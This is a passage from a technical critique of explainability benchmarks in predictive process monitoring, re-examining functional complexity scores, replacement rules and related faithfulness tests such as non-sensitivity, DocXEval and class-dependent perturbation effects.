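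Stevens and De Smedt make a similar comparison for control flow. XGBoost scores 91.78 with 50 attributes and the forest scores 90.32 with 222, so they infer that XGBoost's attributes are more important. The gap of 1.46 points is too small to support this. The standard error of a score near 91% is about 2.4 percentage points if the test data contain the latest fifth of the applications, about 140, and the rows of each application respond alike.

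### Errors in the text and the table

The logistic regression must have used some control-flow attributes. The paper's table lists 12 of them and a score of 95.84, and replacing attributes whose coefficients are zero can't change any predicted label. The text contradicts the table by stating that the model used none and therefore didn't learn what the label depends on. But the text also states that the four most parsimonious models used no more than 15 attributes, which matches the logistic regression's 12 control-flow and 3 case attributes.

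Stevens and De Smedt wonder how a model without control flow could be right in almost 94% of cases, but that figure is the model's AUC, not the share of cases it labels correctly.

The error affects their advice for this log. They recommend the rule model and criticize the logistic regression for supposedly failing to learn about control flow. Without that objection, the choice is between a logistic regression with an AUC about four points higher and a rule model that uses 6 attributes instead of 15. The rule model is still a reasonable choice for someone who wants the shortest explanation.

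The paper also has smaller slips. The text mentions 99 event attributes where the table has 88, and one heading in the table names the third municipality, although the AUCs are those of the first. The CNN's LOD@10 is given as 3.61, the square root of 13, but two lists of ten attributes can't produce that value. The differences between their group counts add up to zero, so the squares of those differences add up to an even number. Either at least one list didn't have ten attributes, or the figure is wrong.

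Stevens and De Smedt published the journal version in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2024. Its abstract describes the same thirteen logs and seven models but doesn't give the scores or mention corrections, so it's worth checking the logistic regression's result against the table in that version before citing it.

The benchmark ends with X-MOP, a set of guidelines for choosing a model. They recommend the rule model if explainability matters much more than accuracy, neural networks if parsimony is very important, XGBoost if faithfulness is very important, and otherwise a logistic regression, logit leaf model or random forest. The advice on neural networks mostly reflects how the benchmark counts attributes, since the networks take 29 attributes as input while the other models take 389 columns.

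### Why the control-flow scores exceed 90

Stevens and De Smedt expected high control-flow scores on this log and take them as a sign that the models learned what the label depends on. The models do use control flow, but the size of the scores depends heavily on the replacement rule.

A true shuffle could hardly change so many labels. If a model labels 23% of the rows with the rarer outcome, and control flow is independent of the other groups, moving the control-flow columns as a block changes at most about 35% of the labels on average. The 2023 algorithm instead gives every column a value different from its original one. A row covers at most 40 events, so at least 226 of the 266 activity counts are zero. The algorithm makes all these zeros positive, except for activities that never occur in the test data. An application with three steps can therefore become one with more than 200 different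 activities.

Altered rows like these resemble one another much more than the originals did, so a model may give nearly all of them the same label. The score is then about the share of original rows that the model gave the other label. A model that labels 95% of the original rows "regular" and every altered row "deviant" scores 95%, even if it has learned nothing about receipts or missing data.

A high score can also come from a single column, as with the fraud check in the eight loan applications. If staff retrieve missing data at most once per application, a model that predicts "regular" when they have done so and "deviant" when they haven't would likewise score 100%.

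Surprisingly, a model that applied the full rule to the steps so far could get a much lower score. Suppose each of the two activities happens at most once, and never in the wrong order:

| Receipt sent | Missing data retrieved | Label | Receipt after the change | Data retrieved after the change | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | regular | yes | yes | regular |
| yes | no | deviant | no | yes | regular |
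| yes | yes | regular | no | no | regular |
| no | yes | regular | yes | no | **deviant** |

Only the second and fourth kinds of row change their label. If 23% of the rows are of the second kind and almost none are of the fourth, the score is about 23%. A model that had learned exactly this rule would therefore not score above 90%. Scores that high fit better with a model that relies on one or two columns, or one that responds uniformly to rows full of activities.

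The models may also have had an easy task. Teinemaa and colleagues didn't cut the permit applications before the decisive steps, because the label isn't final until an application ends. Many rows therefore already show whether staff have retrieved missing data. A model can get a high AUC by using this information, so a few columns could plausibly dominate.

### A logistic regression that barely responded

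The 2022 version contains the opposite result for the third municipality, BPIC2015(3), whose labels follow the same rule. A logistic regression gave weight to 160 control-flow attributes, but replacing their values changed only 1.30% of its predicted labels. Taken at face value, the two results imply that control flow matters more than seventy times as much to one logistic regression as to another with almost the same task.

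The replacement rule is a more likely cause, because the 2022 pseudocode exempted columns with only two values, such as the count of an activity that never happens twice in one application. Stevens and De Smedt report an events-to-activities ratio of about 1 for the permit logs, which suggests that most activities happen only once per application. The 2022 experiments also included an encoding that keeps the order of the steps by giving each position its own 0/1 columns for the activities. The exemption would leave nearly all of those columns unchanged.

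The 1.30% may thus come from the few columns that the algorithm was allowed to alter, so it gives no good reason to doubt the 160 weights. It doesn't confirm them either, because a logistic regression can give small weights to many columns that hardly affect its labels. Running the 2022 and 2023 rules on the same trained model would show how much of the difference comes from the rules.

### Near-zero scores for all three groups

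The exemption can't explain the neural networks' scores in the 2023 table, because their single control-flow attribute, the activity, has hundreds of possible values. The networks' scores for control-flow and event attributes are also close to zero when averaged over the logs, so the permit log isn't a special case.

Every control-flow and event attribute receives some attention weight, yet replacing all of their values seems to have no influence on the predictions. Stevens and De Smedt write that this "casts considerable doubt on the interpretation of the generated explanations". Part of the contradiction was unavoidable, since attention weights are never zero.

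Both networks must use at least one of the three groups. Every input belongs to one of them, so a network that ignored all three would give every application the same output and have an AUC of 50, whereas these networks have AUCs of about 90. Their scores for each group are also above zero, so if the networks are deterministic, replacing each group changed at least one label.

The networks' scores are probably fractions in a table of percentages. If the test data contain about 140 applications with at most 40 rows each, they have no more than about 5,600 rows. Changing one label, which gives the smallest possible score above zero, would then give at least about 0.018%, which rounds to 0.02%. The score of 0.01 for the case attributes then can't be a percentage, unless it is an average over several runs. As fractions, the scores are about 2%, 1% and 3% for the LSTM and 3%, 1% and 3% for the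 CNN.

The statement that the predictions "always remain unchanged" is therefore too strong, but the scores are still far below those of the other models, so something else must also be lowering them.

The groups may be redundant, so that one can stand in for another, as in the majority example. The LSTM and CNN might combine the activities with times and other details of the same events. But the case attributes are unlikely to substitute for the activities, because they are fixed from the start and can't record whether staff later retrieve missing data. The other models also changed most of their labels when control flow was permuted, though this doesn't settle whether the groups are redundant, because two models can rely on the same groups to different degrees.

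The networks' outputs may change a lot without crossing the 0.5 threshold, especially since one outcome is rare. A network that labels only 1.5% of the rows with the rarer outcome could score at most about 3% under a true shuffle, which is close to the scores in the table, and its AUC could still be 90.

However, the threshold can explain the near-zero scores only if the networks' probabilities for the rarer outcome are much too low. Suppose a network's raw scores for the two outcomes follow normal curves of equal width, and the network converts them into accurate probabilities. With an AUC of 90 and 23% of the rows in the rarer class, about 18% of the probabilities would exceed 0.5, and exchanging whole rows would change about 30% of the predicted labels. The benchmark doesn't report how many rows each network assigned to each outcome, which would be enough to check this.

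The IRC does suggest that the networks respond to their inputs. A rank correlation is undefined if all values in one of the lists are equal. The LSTM has an IRC of 0.40 and the CNN −0.07, so replacing different attributes one at a time must have changed their predictions by different amounts, though these amounts could be tiny.

The pseudocode doesn't specify how to alter a sequence. If only one step out of 40 received a new activity, a network could still use the other 39, and few labels would change. That result would come from a fault in the test and would not be evidence about the explanations.

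The near-zero scores add little support to the conclusion that the attention weights are doubtful, because faithful explanations would give the same scores if the groups were redundant, the threshold was badly placed or the replacement was incomplete. The conclusion may still be correct, since there are independent reasons to distrust attention.

### A rerun that would separate the explanations

A rerun can use the networks as they are, without training new ones. It should first give every score as a percentage, together with the number of changed labels and the number of rows. Then it should record the average change in output, replace all three groups together as well as one at a time, and repeat the count with a threshold at which each network assigns the rarer outcome to as many rows as really have it. The remaining explanations predict different results:

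| Cause of the near-zero scores | Outputs when one group changes | Labels when all groups change | Labels when one group changes, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups repeat each other's information | Move little | Many change | Few change |
| The outputs stay on one side of 0.5 | Move clearly | Few change | Many change |
| Only a few steps receive new values | Move little | Few change | Few change |

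More than one cause may apply, which would give mixed results. Exchanging the complete inputs of different applications is a further check, and should lower the AUC to about 50. If the AUC stays near 90, the new values aren't reaching the network properly.

For the other five models, the rerun should move the control-flow columns as a block between applications with the same number of steps, to avoid creating rows with hundreds of activities. If the logistic regression's score falls from 96% to 30%, it is still close to the highest score a shuffle can produce, which means control flow decides most of the model's labels. If it falls to 2%, the original score came almost entirely from unrealistic rows.

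A later study that De Smedt co-wrote, *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026), explains the predictions of LSTMs, including one for the same municipality. Two of its choices would also help. It removed cases that already contained activities revealing the outcome, so the network couldn't base its predictions on them, and it measured changes in the predicted probability instead of the label.

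Their method divides a case into segments of consecutive steps and computes a Shapley value for each. It hides a segment by replacing its events with a typical event, made up of the most common or average values. The Shapley values of all segments add up to the difference between the output for the real case and the output for a case made only of typical events. If a network didn't respond to its inputs, this difference would be zero for every application. Computing it for the 2023 networks requires only two outputs per application and doesn't use the threshold.

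## Other tests that change inputs to check an explanation

Functional complexity does not use the explanation's weights. Several other tests also change a model's inputs, but they use the weights to score the explanation itself.

### Counting mismatches

The closest of these tests in purpose is non-sensitivity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, defined for the explanation of a single case. It compares two sets of attributes. The set $A_0$ contains the attributes to which the explanation gives zero weight. The set $X_0$ contains the attributes that the model ignores, meaning that the output stays the same when random values replace that attribute alone. The score is the number of attributes that belong to one set but not the other:

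$$NS = |A_0 \,\triangle\, X_0|$$

The score is the number of attributes that the explanation includes but the model doesn't use, plus the number that the model uses but the explanation leaves out, so the best score is 0.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the measure on a function with six inputs between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0+x_1} - x_3\sin x_2 + x_2$$

The last two inputs, $x_4$ and $x_5$, don't appear in the formula. The table shows two kinds of attribution for the case they used, which has an output of 1.40. Saliency is the size of the gradient, and the other method multiplies the gradient by the input's value. The last column shows how much the output changes when only that input goes from 0 to 1.

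| Input | Value | Saliency | Gradient × input | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.33 | 1.85 |
| $x_1$ | 0.48 | 1.37 | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| $x_2$ | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| $x_3$ | 0.99 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| $x_4$ | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_5$ | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give zero weight to exactly the two ignored inputs, so both score 0. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, also scores 0. Random weights score 2 because they are nonzero for all six inputs.

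This was an easy test for gradient methods, since the gradient for a variable missing from the formula is always zero. A score of 0 also gives no information about the sizes of the other weights. Gradient × input ranks $x_3$ above $x_0$, although $x_0$ can move the output more than three times as far. To detect such errors, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use a separate rank correlation, built the same way as the importance rank correlation in the process benchmark. It is 0.99 for saliency, 0.82 for gradient × input and 0.59 for integrated gradients.

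Non-sensitivity can detect the error that functional complexity was meant to find, and it doesn't depend on whether the output crosses a threshold. But because it changes one attribute at a time, it fails when attributes duplicate each other. In the earlier majority example, three columns recorded missing documents and the model followed any two of them. Changing one column never changes the output, so $X_0$ contains all three. The correct Shapley values of 1/6 each get a score of 3, the worst possible, while an explanation that gives every attribute zero weight would get a perfect 0.

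The score also combines two errors. On the six-input function, an explanation that assigns importance to $x_4$ and $x_5$ scores 2, and so does one that correctly leaves them out but also leaves out $x_0$ and $x_1$, the two most influential inputs. Comparing functional complexity with a group's weights separates these errors.

### Groups of inputs in document models

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) adapts non-sensitivity to groups of inputs. It compares 13 attribution methods using 17 measures on models that read scanned documents. The eight data sets cover three tasks: sorting documents by type, labelling the words on forms and receipts, and answering questions about a page. Of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa receive the words and their order, LiLT also receives their positions on the page, and LayoutLMv3 receives all of this plus an image of the page.

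These models represent each word by hundreds of numbers, so a weight for a single number would mean little to a reader. Saifullah and colleagues therefore group the numbers that encode a word's text, and do the same for its place in the sequence and its position on the page. Each small patch of the image is also a group. They add up the weights in each group and adjust for the group's size. Positive and negative weights can cancel, so a group that the model uses may have a total near zero.

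To decide whether the model ignores group $k$, they replace it with a fixed neutral value, such as a mask symbol for a word, and compute the squared relative change in output:

$$v_k = \left(\frac{f(x'_k) - f(x)}{f(x)}\right)^2$$

A group counts as ignored if $v_k$ is below 0.1, and as having no weight if its total is below 0.001 in absolute value. The score is the number of mismatches divided by the number of groups. The test replaces 1% of the groups together at each step to save computing time.

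The threshold of 0.1 is high, because it corresponds to a relative change of 32%. If a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 and replacing some words lowers it to 0.65, those words still count as ignored, and an explanation that correctly gives them weight gets a worse score. Replacing 1% of a long document probably rarely changes the output that much. Most groups would then count as ignored, and the score would mainly reflect how many groups the explanation gave a noticeable weight.

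The results are consistent with this. LIME and occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in output, ranked best on non-sensitivity. LIME's surrogate model in this study was a Lasso, so it set many weights to exactly zero. Most of the 13 methods did not differ significantly. Neither the ranking nor the underlying scores can show how often the methods gave weight to groups the model ignored, because the scores also count groups the model used that received no weight.

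The study also left unclear how much LayoutLMv3 relies on the page image, which functional complexity could help measure. Saifullah and colleagues took the top-weighted 10% of groups in each explanation and calculated what share came from the image. On a collection with 16 types of document, this share differed widely among the three best methods overall, at 18% for integrated gradients, 59% for occlusion and 83% for attention weights. Exchanging whole page images between documents and counting the changed labels would test the model directly, without relying on any of these methods.

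For one set of receipts, integrated gradients and occlusion attributed 0% to the image, but attention attributed 32%. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that models could omit the image for this kind of task to save computation. Exchanging images between receipts would be a quick first check, but only retraining would show whether a model without images is as accurate.

### When tests agree with each other

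In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models on 32 data sets. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces one attribute at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that attribute's weight.

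They used two tests of faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the attributes' weights and the changes in output when the test replaces those attributes. Selectivity replaces the attributes in order of weight, starting with the largest, and measures how quickly the output falls. The table shows average results for models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 70% and 75%, on cases that all three kinds of model classified correctly.

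| Test | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |

Feature ablation scores far higher than the other two methods on the first test, but all three score about the same on the second. Pereira and colleagues suggest that feature ablation does so well on the first test because the method and the test use similar calculations. An explanation that lists what happens when each attribute is replaced will naturally agree with a test that replaces each attribute, so the high correlation is not independent evidence that feature ablation is the most faithful method. The same concern applies to occlusion's good results in *DocXEval*, where the attribution methods and the tests used the same neutral values.

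Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement overall. Five of their faithfulness tests ranked the methods in similar orders, and a sixth agreed with them moderately. Two others gave rankings unrelated to the rest. One of these required the output to rise at every step as inputs were added back, so a little noise could make almost any explanation fail. The agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all replace inputs with the same neutral values and could share errors. The comparison did not include non-sensitivity.

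### Other measures called complexity

Pereira and colleagues also report a measure called complexity, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is the entropy of an explanation's weights. If $p_k$ is the size of attribute $k$'s weight as a share of the total, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 if one attribute has all the weight, and it is highest if all attributes have equal weights.

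Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez define "effective complexity" as the smallest number of top-weighted attributes that an analyst must hold fixed so that varying all the others barely affects the prediction.

The earlier example with eight loan applications shows how these measures differ. The model denied an application if staff had checked it for fraud, and ignored the amount and the purpose. Here are the scores for three possible explanations, with functional complexity averaged over all shuffles:

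| Weights for fraud check, amount, purpose | Parsimony | Entropy | Effective complexity | Non-sensitivity | Functional complexity: control flow | Functional complexity: case attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3 | 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 37.5% | 0% |

Functional complexity is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the explanation. Entropy depends only on the explanation, so these weights would have the same entropy for any model. Effective complexity depends on both the model and the explanation. In the last row, the fraud check has the smallest weight, so the analyst has to fix all three attributes before the prediction is stable.

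Entropy is also hard to compare between data sets because its maximum rises with the number of attributes. Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of attributes. For their most accurate models, on cases that all the models got wrong, the average entropy was 5.2 for Kernel SHAP (equivalent to about 185 equal weights) and 2.6 for feature ablation (equivalent to 13). Effective complexity had almost no correlation with the other complexity measures in *DocXEval*, so sharing the name "complexity" is no reason to expect measures to give similar results.

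One experiment by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez comes close to measuring functional complexity for a single case. They explained how a neural network had classified a news excerpt in which 25 words and symbols received weight. The effective complexity was 6 for integrated gradients and 17 for saliency. For each method, they kept that many top-weighted words and replaced the others with random ones. The label stayed the same in 76% of the altered texts for integrated gradients and 77% for saliency. Replacing the supposedly unimportant words therefore changed the label in 24% and 23% of the texts, which would be the functional complexity scores for those words.

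### How replacement values can favour one class

When a test replaces inputs to check an explanation, the result can depend on the replacement values. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using two neural networks, five attribution methods and four data sets of measurements over time. Their test replaces the time points with the largest attribution weights first and tracks the probability of the predicted class. It then repeats this from the original series, replacing the points with the smallest weights first. The score is the average gap between the two probability curves. It is positive if the points with large weights matter more, and negative if they matter less.

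On a data set called Wafer, one of the networks produced these average scores:

| Replacement values | Occlusion | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.278 | 0.050 |
| Random noise with the series' own mean and spread | −0.204 | 0.177 |

An analyst who replaced time points with zeros would prefer occlusion to Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. If the analyst used noise instead, they would conclude that occlusion ranks the time points worse than chance and would prefer Gradient SHAP.

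An average can also hide a difference between classes. On another data set, FordA, occlusion scored 0.205 with zeros. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the gap between the two classes' average scores, which left −0.001. If the classes are equally large, this is the lower of the two class averages, so the explanations looked good for one class, with a score of about 0.41, and no better than a random ranking for the other.

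Baer and colleagues think this happens because a network learns to associate certain values with a class. If it associates zeros with class 0, replacing points with zeros in a case already predicted as class 0 supports that prediction, even if the points were important. Their results fit this explanation but don't isolate the mechanism.

The same effect could distort functional complexity in the toy loan model, which denies applications with two or more calls. Replacing every number of calls with 0 turns all denials into acceptances and leaves the acceptances unchanged. Replacing every number with 3 does the opposite. If the model accepts 95% of applications, the first replacement changes 5% of the labels and the second changes 95%.

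Shuffling avoids having to choose a single value, but it still affects the two classes differently. If 5% of applications are denied and the calls alone decide the label, a shuffle flips about 95% of denials and 5% of acceptances. The overall score of 9.5% describes neither class well, so the bank should report functional complexity separately for applications that the model originally accepted and those it denied.

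### Later tests on process models

Sahatova and colleagues report results by predicted class, and cite this work on time series as their reason. They compared their explanations by segment with explanations that give each event its own Shapley value. They took the first 30 events of each case and replaced the highest-ranked events or segments, covering 40% of those events, with averages from 100 training cases. They measured the relative change in output, then repeated the test on the remaining events. If an explanation is faithful, the first change should be large and the second small.

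These are the average results for the Dutch loan log:

| Predicted outcome | Explanation by | Change after replacing the highest-ranked part | Change after replacing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Event | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Accepted | Segment | 1.278 | 0.233 |
| Cancelled | Event | 0.832 | 0.005 |
| Cancelled | Segment | 0.769 | 0.008 |

The changes for accepted applications are large partly because the output is the probability of cancellation, which starts near zero for them. A rise from 0.05 to 0.15 is a relative change of 2, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a relative change of only 0.11, so the changes for the two outcomes are not directly comparable.

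Sahatova and colleagues conclude that explanations by event are slightly more faithful, while explanations by segment are easier to understand. Their figures support the first claim for cancelled applications. For accepted applications, explanations by segment did better in both columns, although the results varied a lot from case to case.

The bank could not use this test to find out whether a model uses the officer attribute. A segment contains all of the model's inputs for a few steps, whereas an attribute group contains one kind of information for every step. The LSTMs also received only activities and times, not the officer.

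*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) estimates each event's responsibility for a prediction, taking the structure of the process into account. This approach could help with redundant inputs. In the theory of causality it builds on, responsibility is usually defined as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one alters the result. In the majority example, changing one column has no effect until another has changed, so $k = 1$ and each column has a responsibility of 1/2.

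Other research examines whether explanations are stable. Sahatova and colleagues cite a study that compared LIME and Shapley explanations of process outcomes under different encodings of the trace. Stability is useful, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

Functional complexity is not among the 17 measures in *DocXEval* or the five that Pereira and colleagues used. Sahatova and colleagues didn't use it either, although De Smedt was a co-author.
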